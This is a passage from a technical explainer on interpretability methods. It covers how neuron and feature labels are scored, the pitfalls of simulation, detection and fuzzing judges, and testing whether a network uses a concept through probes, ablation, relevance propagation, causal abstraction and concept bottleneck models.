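| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall gives the correct label "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three metrics, only intersection over union scores "pet" above all the other labels.

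Researchers commonly use both one-sided metrics. They measure recall when they show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether the label describes them. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels essentially measured recall. Researchers measure precision when they collect new pictures of what the label names and count how many activate the unit, as Dalal and colleagues did to confirm labels from concept induction. The pets neuron would pass their 80% criterion under the label "dog".

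### Damaging the right label on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the metrics. Both start from a unit and the list for its correct concept. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. To pass a test, a metric must score the changed list at least 0.001 lower than the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

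They ran the tests on image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 metrics, the first five in this table, passed every test. Each percentage is the share of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely the two lists rise and fall together | 99.4% | 99.9% |
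| Cosine similarity | The same, without subtracting the averages first | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | Overlap as a share of everything in either set | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | Active inputs that have the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | Inputs with the concept that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% |
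| Accuracy | Inputs on which the two lists agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | How often an active input has a higher concept value than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Top-and-random correlation | Correlation on the strongest inputs plus a random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Results for two further metrics were inconclusive, and the other eleven failed.

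Most failures occur because units are rarely active and concepts rarely appear. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 texts and a label picks out those 10 and another 10. Half of the label's predictions of activity are wrong, and intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the label correctly excludes the other 9,980 texts, and AUC falls only to 0.9995. The coverage score of concept induction is the same as accuracy, which explains why even a useless label could score above 0.96. The problem is worst for SAE features, which are designed to be active very rarely.

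Real labels that are too broad usually add related things, such as bears to pets, rather than random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results.

A reliable metric must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee reliability. Cosine similarity passes, yet adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can change it greatly. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested metrics on units whose concept they knew, mostly output neurons, and checked whether each metric ranked the correct pairs of unit and concept above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Intersection over union scored 0.81, barely above precision at 0.80, although precision had failed the missing-labels test. Metrics that reduce activations to "active"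 or "inactive" lose information and need a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit. Correlation is therefore the best default on this evidence, though hidden units may behave differently from output neurons.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many evaluations look only at the inputs that activate a unit most, because raters then have to judge a few dozen pictures instead of thousands, most of which don't contain the concept. But this leaves out inputs that could prove the label wrong.

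Checking a label only against the pictures that activate a unit most strongly can miss that the label is too broad or too narrow. If a unit responds only to birds in flight, all of its strongest pictures show birds, so "bird" seems to fit perfectly until someone tests a picture of a bird on a branch and the unit does not respond. A unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to dogs may have only cats among its top twenty pictures, so "cat" would seem to fit even though the unit also responds to dogs.

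The same bias affects how labels are written. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels based only on the strongest examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but failed to cover the rest. Sampling evenly from all levels of activation could produce labels too broad to mean anything. If the test also uses only strong examples, it will favour labels based on such examples, whether or not they are right.

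The choice of test collection matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a finding that some neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of text but appeared to do something completely different on another. They suspect that this resulted partly from looking only at the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

### Simulation scoring and the audit of GPT-4's labels

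Human raters cannot judge labels for hundreds of thousands of units, so language models now do most of the judging. OpenAI introduced the best-known procedure, simulation scoring, in its 2023 project on GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model, and GPT-4 wrote each neuron's label from the five excerpts that activated it most. To score a label, GPT-4 used only that label to predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

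*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the labels for all 307,200 neurons scored only 0.15 on average and tended to be too broad. About 1,700 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and these labels looked trustworthy.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron became active. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. In a second test, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered those strings.

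Across these 300 labels, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colour words, responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta". Labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

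Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score drops only if a "2001" appears in the test. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. Top-and-random correlation later showed this weakness in the extra-labels test.

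The audit is stricter than simulation scoring in that it counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word weighs as much as a strong one. Simulation scoring uses a correlation, which strong activations dominate. A label that describes only a neuron's strong responses could therefore do well in simulation scoring and badly in the audit without either test being wrong. This difference doesn't explain the misses on words like "Thursday" as well.

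Later work suggests GPT-4's labels carry some information about the neurons, but not much. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) rescored the labels of 400 neurons with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's original predictions. When Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons, Jev's average fell to 0.017. Most of Jev's improvement over GPT-4 came from distinguishing strong excerpts from weak ones, and little came from finding the right words within them.

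Chen also tried a rule that uses no label. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first, so the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest. Its average correlation was 0.227, higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 did not receive the excerpts' order, so it could not have exploited it. But the comparison shows that a modest score on such data is weak evidence that a label identifies the right words.

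### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute, in which the judge uses the label to classify text. In detection, the judge reads the label and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether they are the ones the label describes. A label that names the right word but omits the context the unit needs to activate can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

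Both methods usually test on a much higher share of active passages than ordinary text contains, which makes broad labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose a test has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and a judge using the label accepts all 50 active passages and 5 of the inactive ones. The judge is right on 95% of the passages. But if the unit is active on only one passage in a thousand in ordinary text, the judge would accept about 100 inactive passages for every active one, so the label's precision would be about 1%. Researchers can oversample active passages to save money, but they then have to weight the results by how common each kind of passage is in ordinary text.

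The way a test is built can also reveal the answer. Chen examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects units and their labels. In runs on GPT-2 Small, the inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked words and the active ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. Language models given the labels scored 0.838. A second rule, given only the marks, scored 0.902 on 500 new units, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

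This does not mean that the judges were counting marks. When Chen equalised the marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but a Llama model, the only judge that could be rerun unchanged, scored almost the same as before. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of labels or SAEs are wrong. But the counting rule does show that a score of 0.84 cannot be called good merely because it is far above 0.5.

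Scores for individual units also depend heavily on incidental choices. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the features of SAEs on two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on all four metrics they tried. They measured reliability as the share of variation that comes from stable differences between units, where 1 is perfect:

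| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

The first number in each pair is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording of the label changed. But no test gave reliable scores for individual units across random draws. In simulation and detection, the ten best units from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many units were much steadier, so comparing two large groups of labels can be sound even when each label's score is mostly due to chance.

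### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how labels score when there is nothing learned to find. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and judged labels for 100 features from each SAE.

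In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits an earlier finding that label scores distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

Labels for random networks can be correct. A network with fixed random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "small", and "small" is then a correct label. The control shows that the scores do depend on whether a unit responds to something describable. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues also support this. When they fixed an SAE's encoder at random, which makes each entry's activation pattern arbitrary, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

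A high average score does not show that the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that SAEs miss what trained models learn. They also found a difference between random and trained networks that the scores did not reflect. In random networks, most features at every depth responded to one word or a handful of words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of their labels still scored well. For example, a feature in the trained Pythia-6.9b had a label about economic development and business, while one in a random version had "small" as the active word in all three of its strongest examples.

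A label can also be much broader than the feature it describes. In one random version, the three strongest examples of a feature all had "Christian" as the active word, but the label listed proper nouns, objects, places, religion and technology.

### What a label report should contain

A credible evaluation uses data that was not used to write the labels. Its report names the text or image collection and says how the examples were chosen. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several independent random draws and treating the scores as unreliable if stable differences between units account for less than half of the variation. Anyone who wants to single out particular units should also check that the same ones score highest in every draw.

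The metric should penalise labels for being too broad and for being too narrow, as correlation and F1 do. It has to be calculated on a representative sample or weighted to match one. If the budget for human raters only covers recall, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining it with precision measured on generated inputs, since each detects errors the other misses.

The report should also include scores for shuffled labels as a random control, to show whether the judge is using the label at all. Chen recommends reporting the best result of any rule that ignores the label, such as counting marks. Researchers who claim that the network learned a concept should also run the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy.

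Finally, the test needs negative cases that resemble the concept, because random ones are usually too easy. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests each label on 24 cases, including negative, borderline and deliberately misleading ones. For the label "copyright notice", good negative cases would be photographs of horses without a copyright notice, shop signs, and a date stamp in the lower left corner of a photograph. If the unit is active on the date stamp, "small lettering in the corner" is a better label.

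## Testing whether the prediction depends on the concept

Suppose the label "copyright notice" has passed every test, so the unit responds only to copyright notices. The network's classification of the picture may still not depend on that unit.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its middle layer has three neurons:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad h_3 = a, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

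The label "first number" fits $h_3$ perfectly, but $h_3$ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it cannot change the sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar construction to argue that reading a concept from activations cannot establish that the network uses it. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) expresses the difference as two questions, "What if I see?" and "What if I do?", and tests of labels answer only the first.

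### Probes and control tasks

Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did with their train networks. A probe is itself a trained model, so it can succeed for the wrong reason. A powerful probe might compute the concept from information that the network never combines, or memorise which examples have the concept.

A control task measures how much the probe can do by itself. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with randomly assigned answers. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real concept and 90% on the random answers has a selectivity of 7 points. One with 92% and 55% has a selectivity of 37 points, which is better evidence that the concept is in the activations. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the concept. For example, a simple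 probe would read $a$ from $h_3$ perfectly and do badly on random answers.

Geiger and colleagues ran an experiment in which information could be read from a network's internals even though the network didn't use it for its prediction. They trained a version of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts "every baker eats no bread". The sentences came from templates, and a known procedure gives the right answer by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step. BERT got 88.5% of the test cases right.

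One step of the procedure works out the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences. Geiger and colleagues could decode this relation with probes at nearly every layer and word position they tried, with similar results whether they measured accuracy or selectivity. They then replaced the activations at one position with those from a run on another pair of sentences, and checked whether BERT's answer changed as it would under the procedure if only this relation changed. It did so at only a few positions, and the best result was in the fourth layer, above the adjective describing the first sentence's object.

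Even there, the match with the procedure held for only some of the 1,000 sampled sentence pairs. The network may still use the other positions, since changing one copy of a piece of information may have no effect if the network has another copy elsewhere.

### Removing a concept

A more direct test is to remove the concept and see whether the output changes. If the concept has its own unit, researchers can set that unit's activation to zero. If it lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, they can subtract the part of the activations $h$ that points that way:

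$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $h \cdot v$ is 2, so $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The reading along $v$ is now zero, and the same operation would make it zero for any other input.

Removing a concept can make it look more important than it is. If a unit's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the output may change only because the value is unusual. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly replaces activations with their values on another input, since the network could have produced those values itself.

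Removal can also make a concept look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. Any large enough deletion does some damage, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing random units or directions.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Testing every unit in this way would take a long time, and a heatmap does not say which units to test. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced for this purpose among others, extends layer-wise relevance propagation so that an explanation shows both which concept contributed and where it is in the picture. It has six steps:

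1. Run a picture through the network and choose the score to explain, such as "dog".
2. Pass the relevance of that score down to a chosen layer in the usual way.
3. Keep the relevance of one unit in that layer, usually a filter, and set that of all the others to zero.
4. Pass the remaining relevance down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for this unit alone.
5. Add up the heatmap to get the unit's contribution to the score.
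6. Collect the pictures in which the unit had the highest relevance, crop them to the relevant parts, and have a person name what they have in common.

In the formula for passing relevance down, the third step adds a factor $\delta_j$, which is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for the others:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_j R_j$$

Suppose a "dog" score of 10 comes from a fur unit with a relevance of 6 and an eye unit with a relevance of 4. The fur unit gets two thirds of its input from the dog's flank and one third from its head, while the eye unit gets all its input from the head.

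| | Flank | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur unit | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Eye unit | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The separate heatmaps show that fur contributes more to the prediction than the dog's face does. A reader who saw only the ordinary heatmap would probably conclude that the network relies mainly on the face, because that heatmap is strongest on the head.

Achtibat and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that identifies bird species. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, but a filter for dotted texture on the body made the largest single contribution. The researchers named these concepts by interpreting example pictures, so the names need the same tests as any other label.

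Choosing the example pictures by relevance can reveal differences that activations don't show. Four filters in an image network all responded to buttons and keys. When the network identified a remote control, the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were roughly reversed. The fourth filter was active on the remote control but had no relevance to that prediction, although it was relevant for typewriters. Labeling all four filters "button" would be accurate but wouldn't explain how the network uses them.

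Achtibat and colleagues trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border and another not to. They showed explanations of predictions on bordered pictures to people recruited online, 25 for each explanation method, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. With Concept Relevance Propagation, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it had influenced the prediction and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it hadn't. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients. Guessing would give 50%. Participants rated Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear of the five methods. They knew about the border in advance, so the result doesn't show that they would have discovered it on their own.

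Relevance divides a network's output score among its units but doesn't show what would happen if a unit were removed. Achtibat and colleagues tested the effect of removing units on a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. They used Concept Relevance Propagation to find the filters most relevant in the watermarked area, then set 20 of them to zero one after another. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe but weren't decisive, because the network also used other evidence.

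One of these filters was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures often had similar watermarks. But the network also used the filter to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so "thin white lines" would be a better label than "watermark".

### Comparing a network with a known procedure

Removing a concept can show that it matters but not what role it plays. In the adding network, removing either $h_1$ or $h_2$ would make the sum wrong, although one holds an intermediate result and the other only a copy of an input. People often know the steps that should lead to an answer, and causal abstraction tests whether a network follows them. Holzinger and co-authors called for a mapping between human model and machine model without explaining how to construct it, and causal abstraction is the most direct way to do so.

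In Geiger and colleagues' method, researchers first write the known procedure as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. They then match the model's variables to places in the network and test the match with an interchange intervention, which swaps activations between two inputs.

For the sum of three numbers, the causal model might first compute $S = a + b$ and then output $S + c$. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain neurons in the network hold $S$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network correctly outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which $S$ is 9. Replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value changes the causal model's output to 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then run the network on the source input, copy the activations of those neurons into the run on the base input, and let the later layers finish. If the hypothesis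 is right, the network will also output 12.

But a single swap can't settle the matter. With these inputs, the network would also answer 12 if the neurons held $b + c$ or $a + c$, because each number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A second source input, (2, 4, 7), separates the possibilities:

| What the copied neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
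|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ | 9 | 10 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 13 |

Neurons that held $a$ and $b$ separately would also get perfect results over all inputs, since copying both numbers has the same effect as copying their sum. To rule this out, researchers can check whether they can change $a$ without changing $b$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such hypotheses layer by layer in a GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers. Its causal models cover the cases where a layer has added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all of them.

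Real networks rarely match a procedure perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Accuracy on the swaps can be low even when the network's ordinary answers are all correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs and two intermediate variables. The four possible input combinations form 16 ordered pairs for each variable, so there are 32 swaps in total. The network is right on all four combinations, but its output differs from the causal model's on 6 of the swaps, so its accuracy on the swaps is 26/32 = 81.25%.

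The accuracy can also be misleadingly high if many swaps should leave the output unchanged. If half of them should, neurons that have no effect on the output will score 50%.

### Learning the mapping

In the simplest version, researchers search for neurons that match each variable. This fails if a variable lies along a direction shared by several neurons. Suppose that two neurons hold a mixture of $S$ and $c$:

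$$h = (0.6\,S - 0.8\,c,\;\; 0.8\,S + 0.6\,c)$$

The base input gives $h = (-0.6, 4.2)$ and the source input gives $(0.6, 10.8)$. If the later layers recover $S$ and $c$ and add them, copying only the first neuron makes the network answer 5.76, and copying only the second makes it answer 15.24. To get 12, one has to copy the part of the activations that lies along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot v\big)\,v = (3, 9)$$

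*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns such directions with a method called distributed alignment search. The method starts with random perpendicular directions, makes swaps along them, and compares the network's outputs with those of the causal model. It then adjusts the directions to make the outputs agree more often, keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers choose in advance which layer to search and how many directions a variable may occupy, and they measure accuracy on input pairs not used for training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used the method in a study concluding that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

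### Mappings that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under five assumptions that, without such a restriction, one can match any procedure for a task to any network that solves it.

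The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, so the activations identify the input exactly, even if the network doesn't use most of that information. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations and compute the intermediate value itself. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead the later layers to the required output, assuming that every output is reachable from that layer. All the swaps succeed even though the procedure is in the mapping, not the network.

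The experiments went further than the proof by succeeding even with networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and the procedure being mapped onto the network checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A small network with random weights also scored over 80% on a separate task that compares pairs of inputs.

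Flexible mappings did not match everything in practice. One procedure for the comparison task stayed at around 50% with every mapping, probably because even the most flexible one was too small. Mappings for the language models also failed on sentences with names absent from their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Researchers can detect this problem by testing mappings on new names.

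The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the mappings, most simply to rotations. With this restriction, the largest Pythia model's score improved roughly as its task performance did, and came close to perfect only once training was complete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do. But most searches have used linear mappings, which would have missed such cases.

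Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction when there is independent reason to believe the network stores the concept linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Researchers who study probes faced the same problem and never settled it. They can still report results for several levels of flexibility, test the mapping on kinds of inputs that were not used to fit it, and try the same mapping on an untrained copy of the network.

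### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same models and tasks. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that are responsible for a behaviour. To test a circuit $C$, they give everything outside it the values from another input, and measure how much of the full network $N$'s preference for the right answer remains:

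$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to the other input, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every part replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full network, −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, then $f$ is 6/8 = 0.75.

The benchmark averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of all sizes. On the task of naming the recipient, the best methods had an average distance of 0.01 to 0.03 in all four language models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections would be the easiest for a person to understand, but they make up only 1% of this average.

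Finding the right connections is harder. Mueller and colleagues also used a network trained to follow a known algorithm, so they could check each connection. The best method scored 0.81 at separating the algorithm's connections from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, one at a time, scored only 0.28. They suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for this method, which is slow, or because the effects of changing connections one at a time do not predict the effect of changing many together.

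The other track tests whether a method can find a variable of a causal model. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The last two rows come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark.

| Mapping | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried one in two-digit addition |
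|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| All activations | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |
| Simplified non-linear training | – | 84 (89) | 53 (65) |
| Full non-linear training | 81 (94) | 83 (89) | – |

Distributed alignment search did best among the original methods, which is unsurprising because it is the only one that learns its directions from the causal model. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since researchers selected both in the same way. SAE features did no better than neurons here and usually did worse, even though people often choose them as easier to label.

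The competition's new methods added non-linear steps to the training of distributed alignment search and outperformed it on cities and multiple-choice questions. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

### A carried one that the network may not use

The carried one was the hardest variable to find. In 27 + 64, for example, a person carries a one into the tens column because 7 + 4 is more than 9. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of this variable in Llama 3.1 8B and wrote that "Future submissions that beat baselines will require genuine progress." In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) beat the rotation baseline with a mapping only slightly more flexible, but then gave evidence that what it found did not correspond to a variable the network uses.

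They explain the problem with an imaginary language model that has a neuron for the gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, with a negative value making it singular. The values along these two directions are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". The difference between them is (2, 0), and the part of it that lies along the diagonal between the two directions is (1, 1). Swapping the diagonal component of "the woman" into "the man" therefore changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb after "the man" becomes plural. The swap makes it seem that gender controls the verb's number, although the model contains no such rule.

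Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because the mapping joins a direction that only distinguishes inputs to one that only changes outputs. They produced the effect of gender on verbs in a real model, Pythia 1B, with a rotation and then a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. The same kind of mapping made swaps of the carried 1 succeed in Llama.

To interpret the mapping for the carried one, they moved the activations to points across its plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carried one lay apart along one diagonal, while moving the activations along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, each input already lay in the region that produces its own answer.

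They also removed the plane altogether. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. The plane is therefore almost unnecessary for addition, unless other parts of the network compensated for its loss. Llama could still have a variable for the carried one, perhaps stored in a non-linear form.

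## Making the model or its explanation use a fixed human vocabulary

Llama's training did not specify where to represent the carried one in addition, or whether to compute one at all, so researchers had to search for it. Developers can avoid such a search by choosing a vocabulary of named concepts before training and making the model compute its answer from them. If the model already exists, analysts can leave its internals alone and describe its input in a vocabulary they chose beforehand.

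### Answering through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into one value per named concept, and an answer predictor $f$ receives only those values:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for deep networks. They tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten radiology concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and on telling 200 bird species apart, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and trained those neurons to match concept labels.

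They compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts and $g$ to the concept labels, separately. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L = L_y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_j\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $L_y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_j$ penalises errors on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is 0, the concepts play no part in training and the result is an ordinary network.

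| Training | Knee X-rays: root mean square error (grades 0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The fixed vocabulary did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, where radiologists use these same concepts to determine the grade. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model matched the unrestricted one. On the birds, the vocabulary lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

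In return, people can correct the model while it runs. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" on an X-ray is an artefact, she can correct the model's value for that concept, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with recorded true values. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, because its $f$ had learned from true values.

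Such a correction changes a value in the model, not the patient's condition. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting "swelling" can still make the predicted grade more accurate, but that doesn't mean treating the swelling would help. The bird simulation was also optimistic, because it assumed an expert who makes no mistakes and gave all birds of a species the same attributes.

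A shared vocabulary can also make irrelevant cues less useful. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place for each species, then changed the pairings for the test. The unrestricted network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, while the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of the attribute.

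An expert won't have time to check 112 attributes for every picture. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) approximate the answer predictor with a few small decision trees and use them to pick the concepts most worth checking. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on pictures from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. A user would probably achieve less, because the experimenters took the concept from the correct class, which a user wouldn't know.

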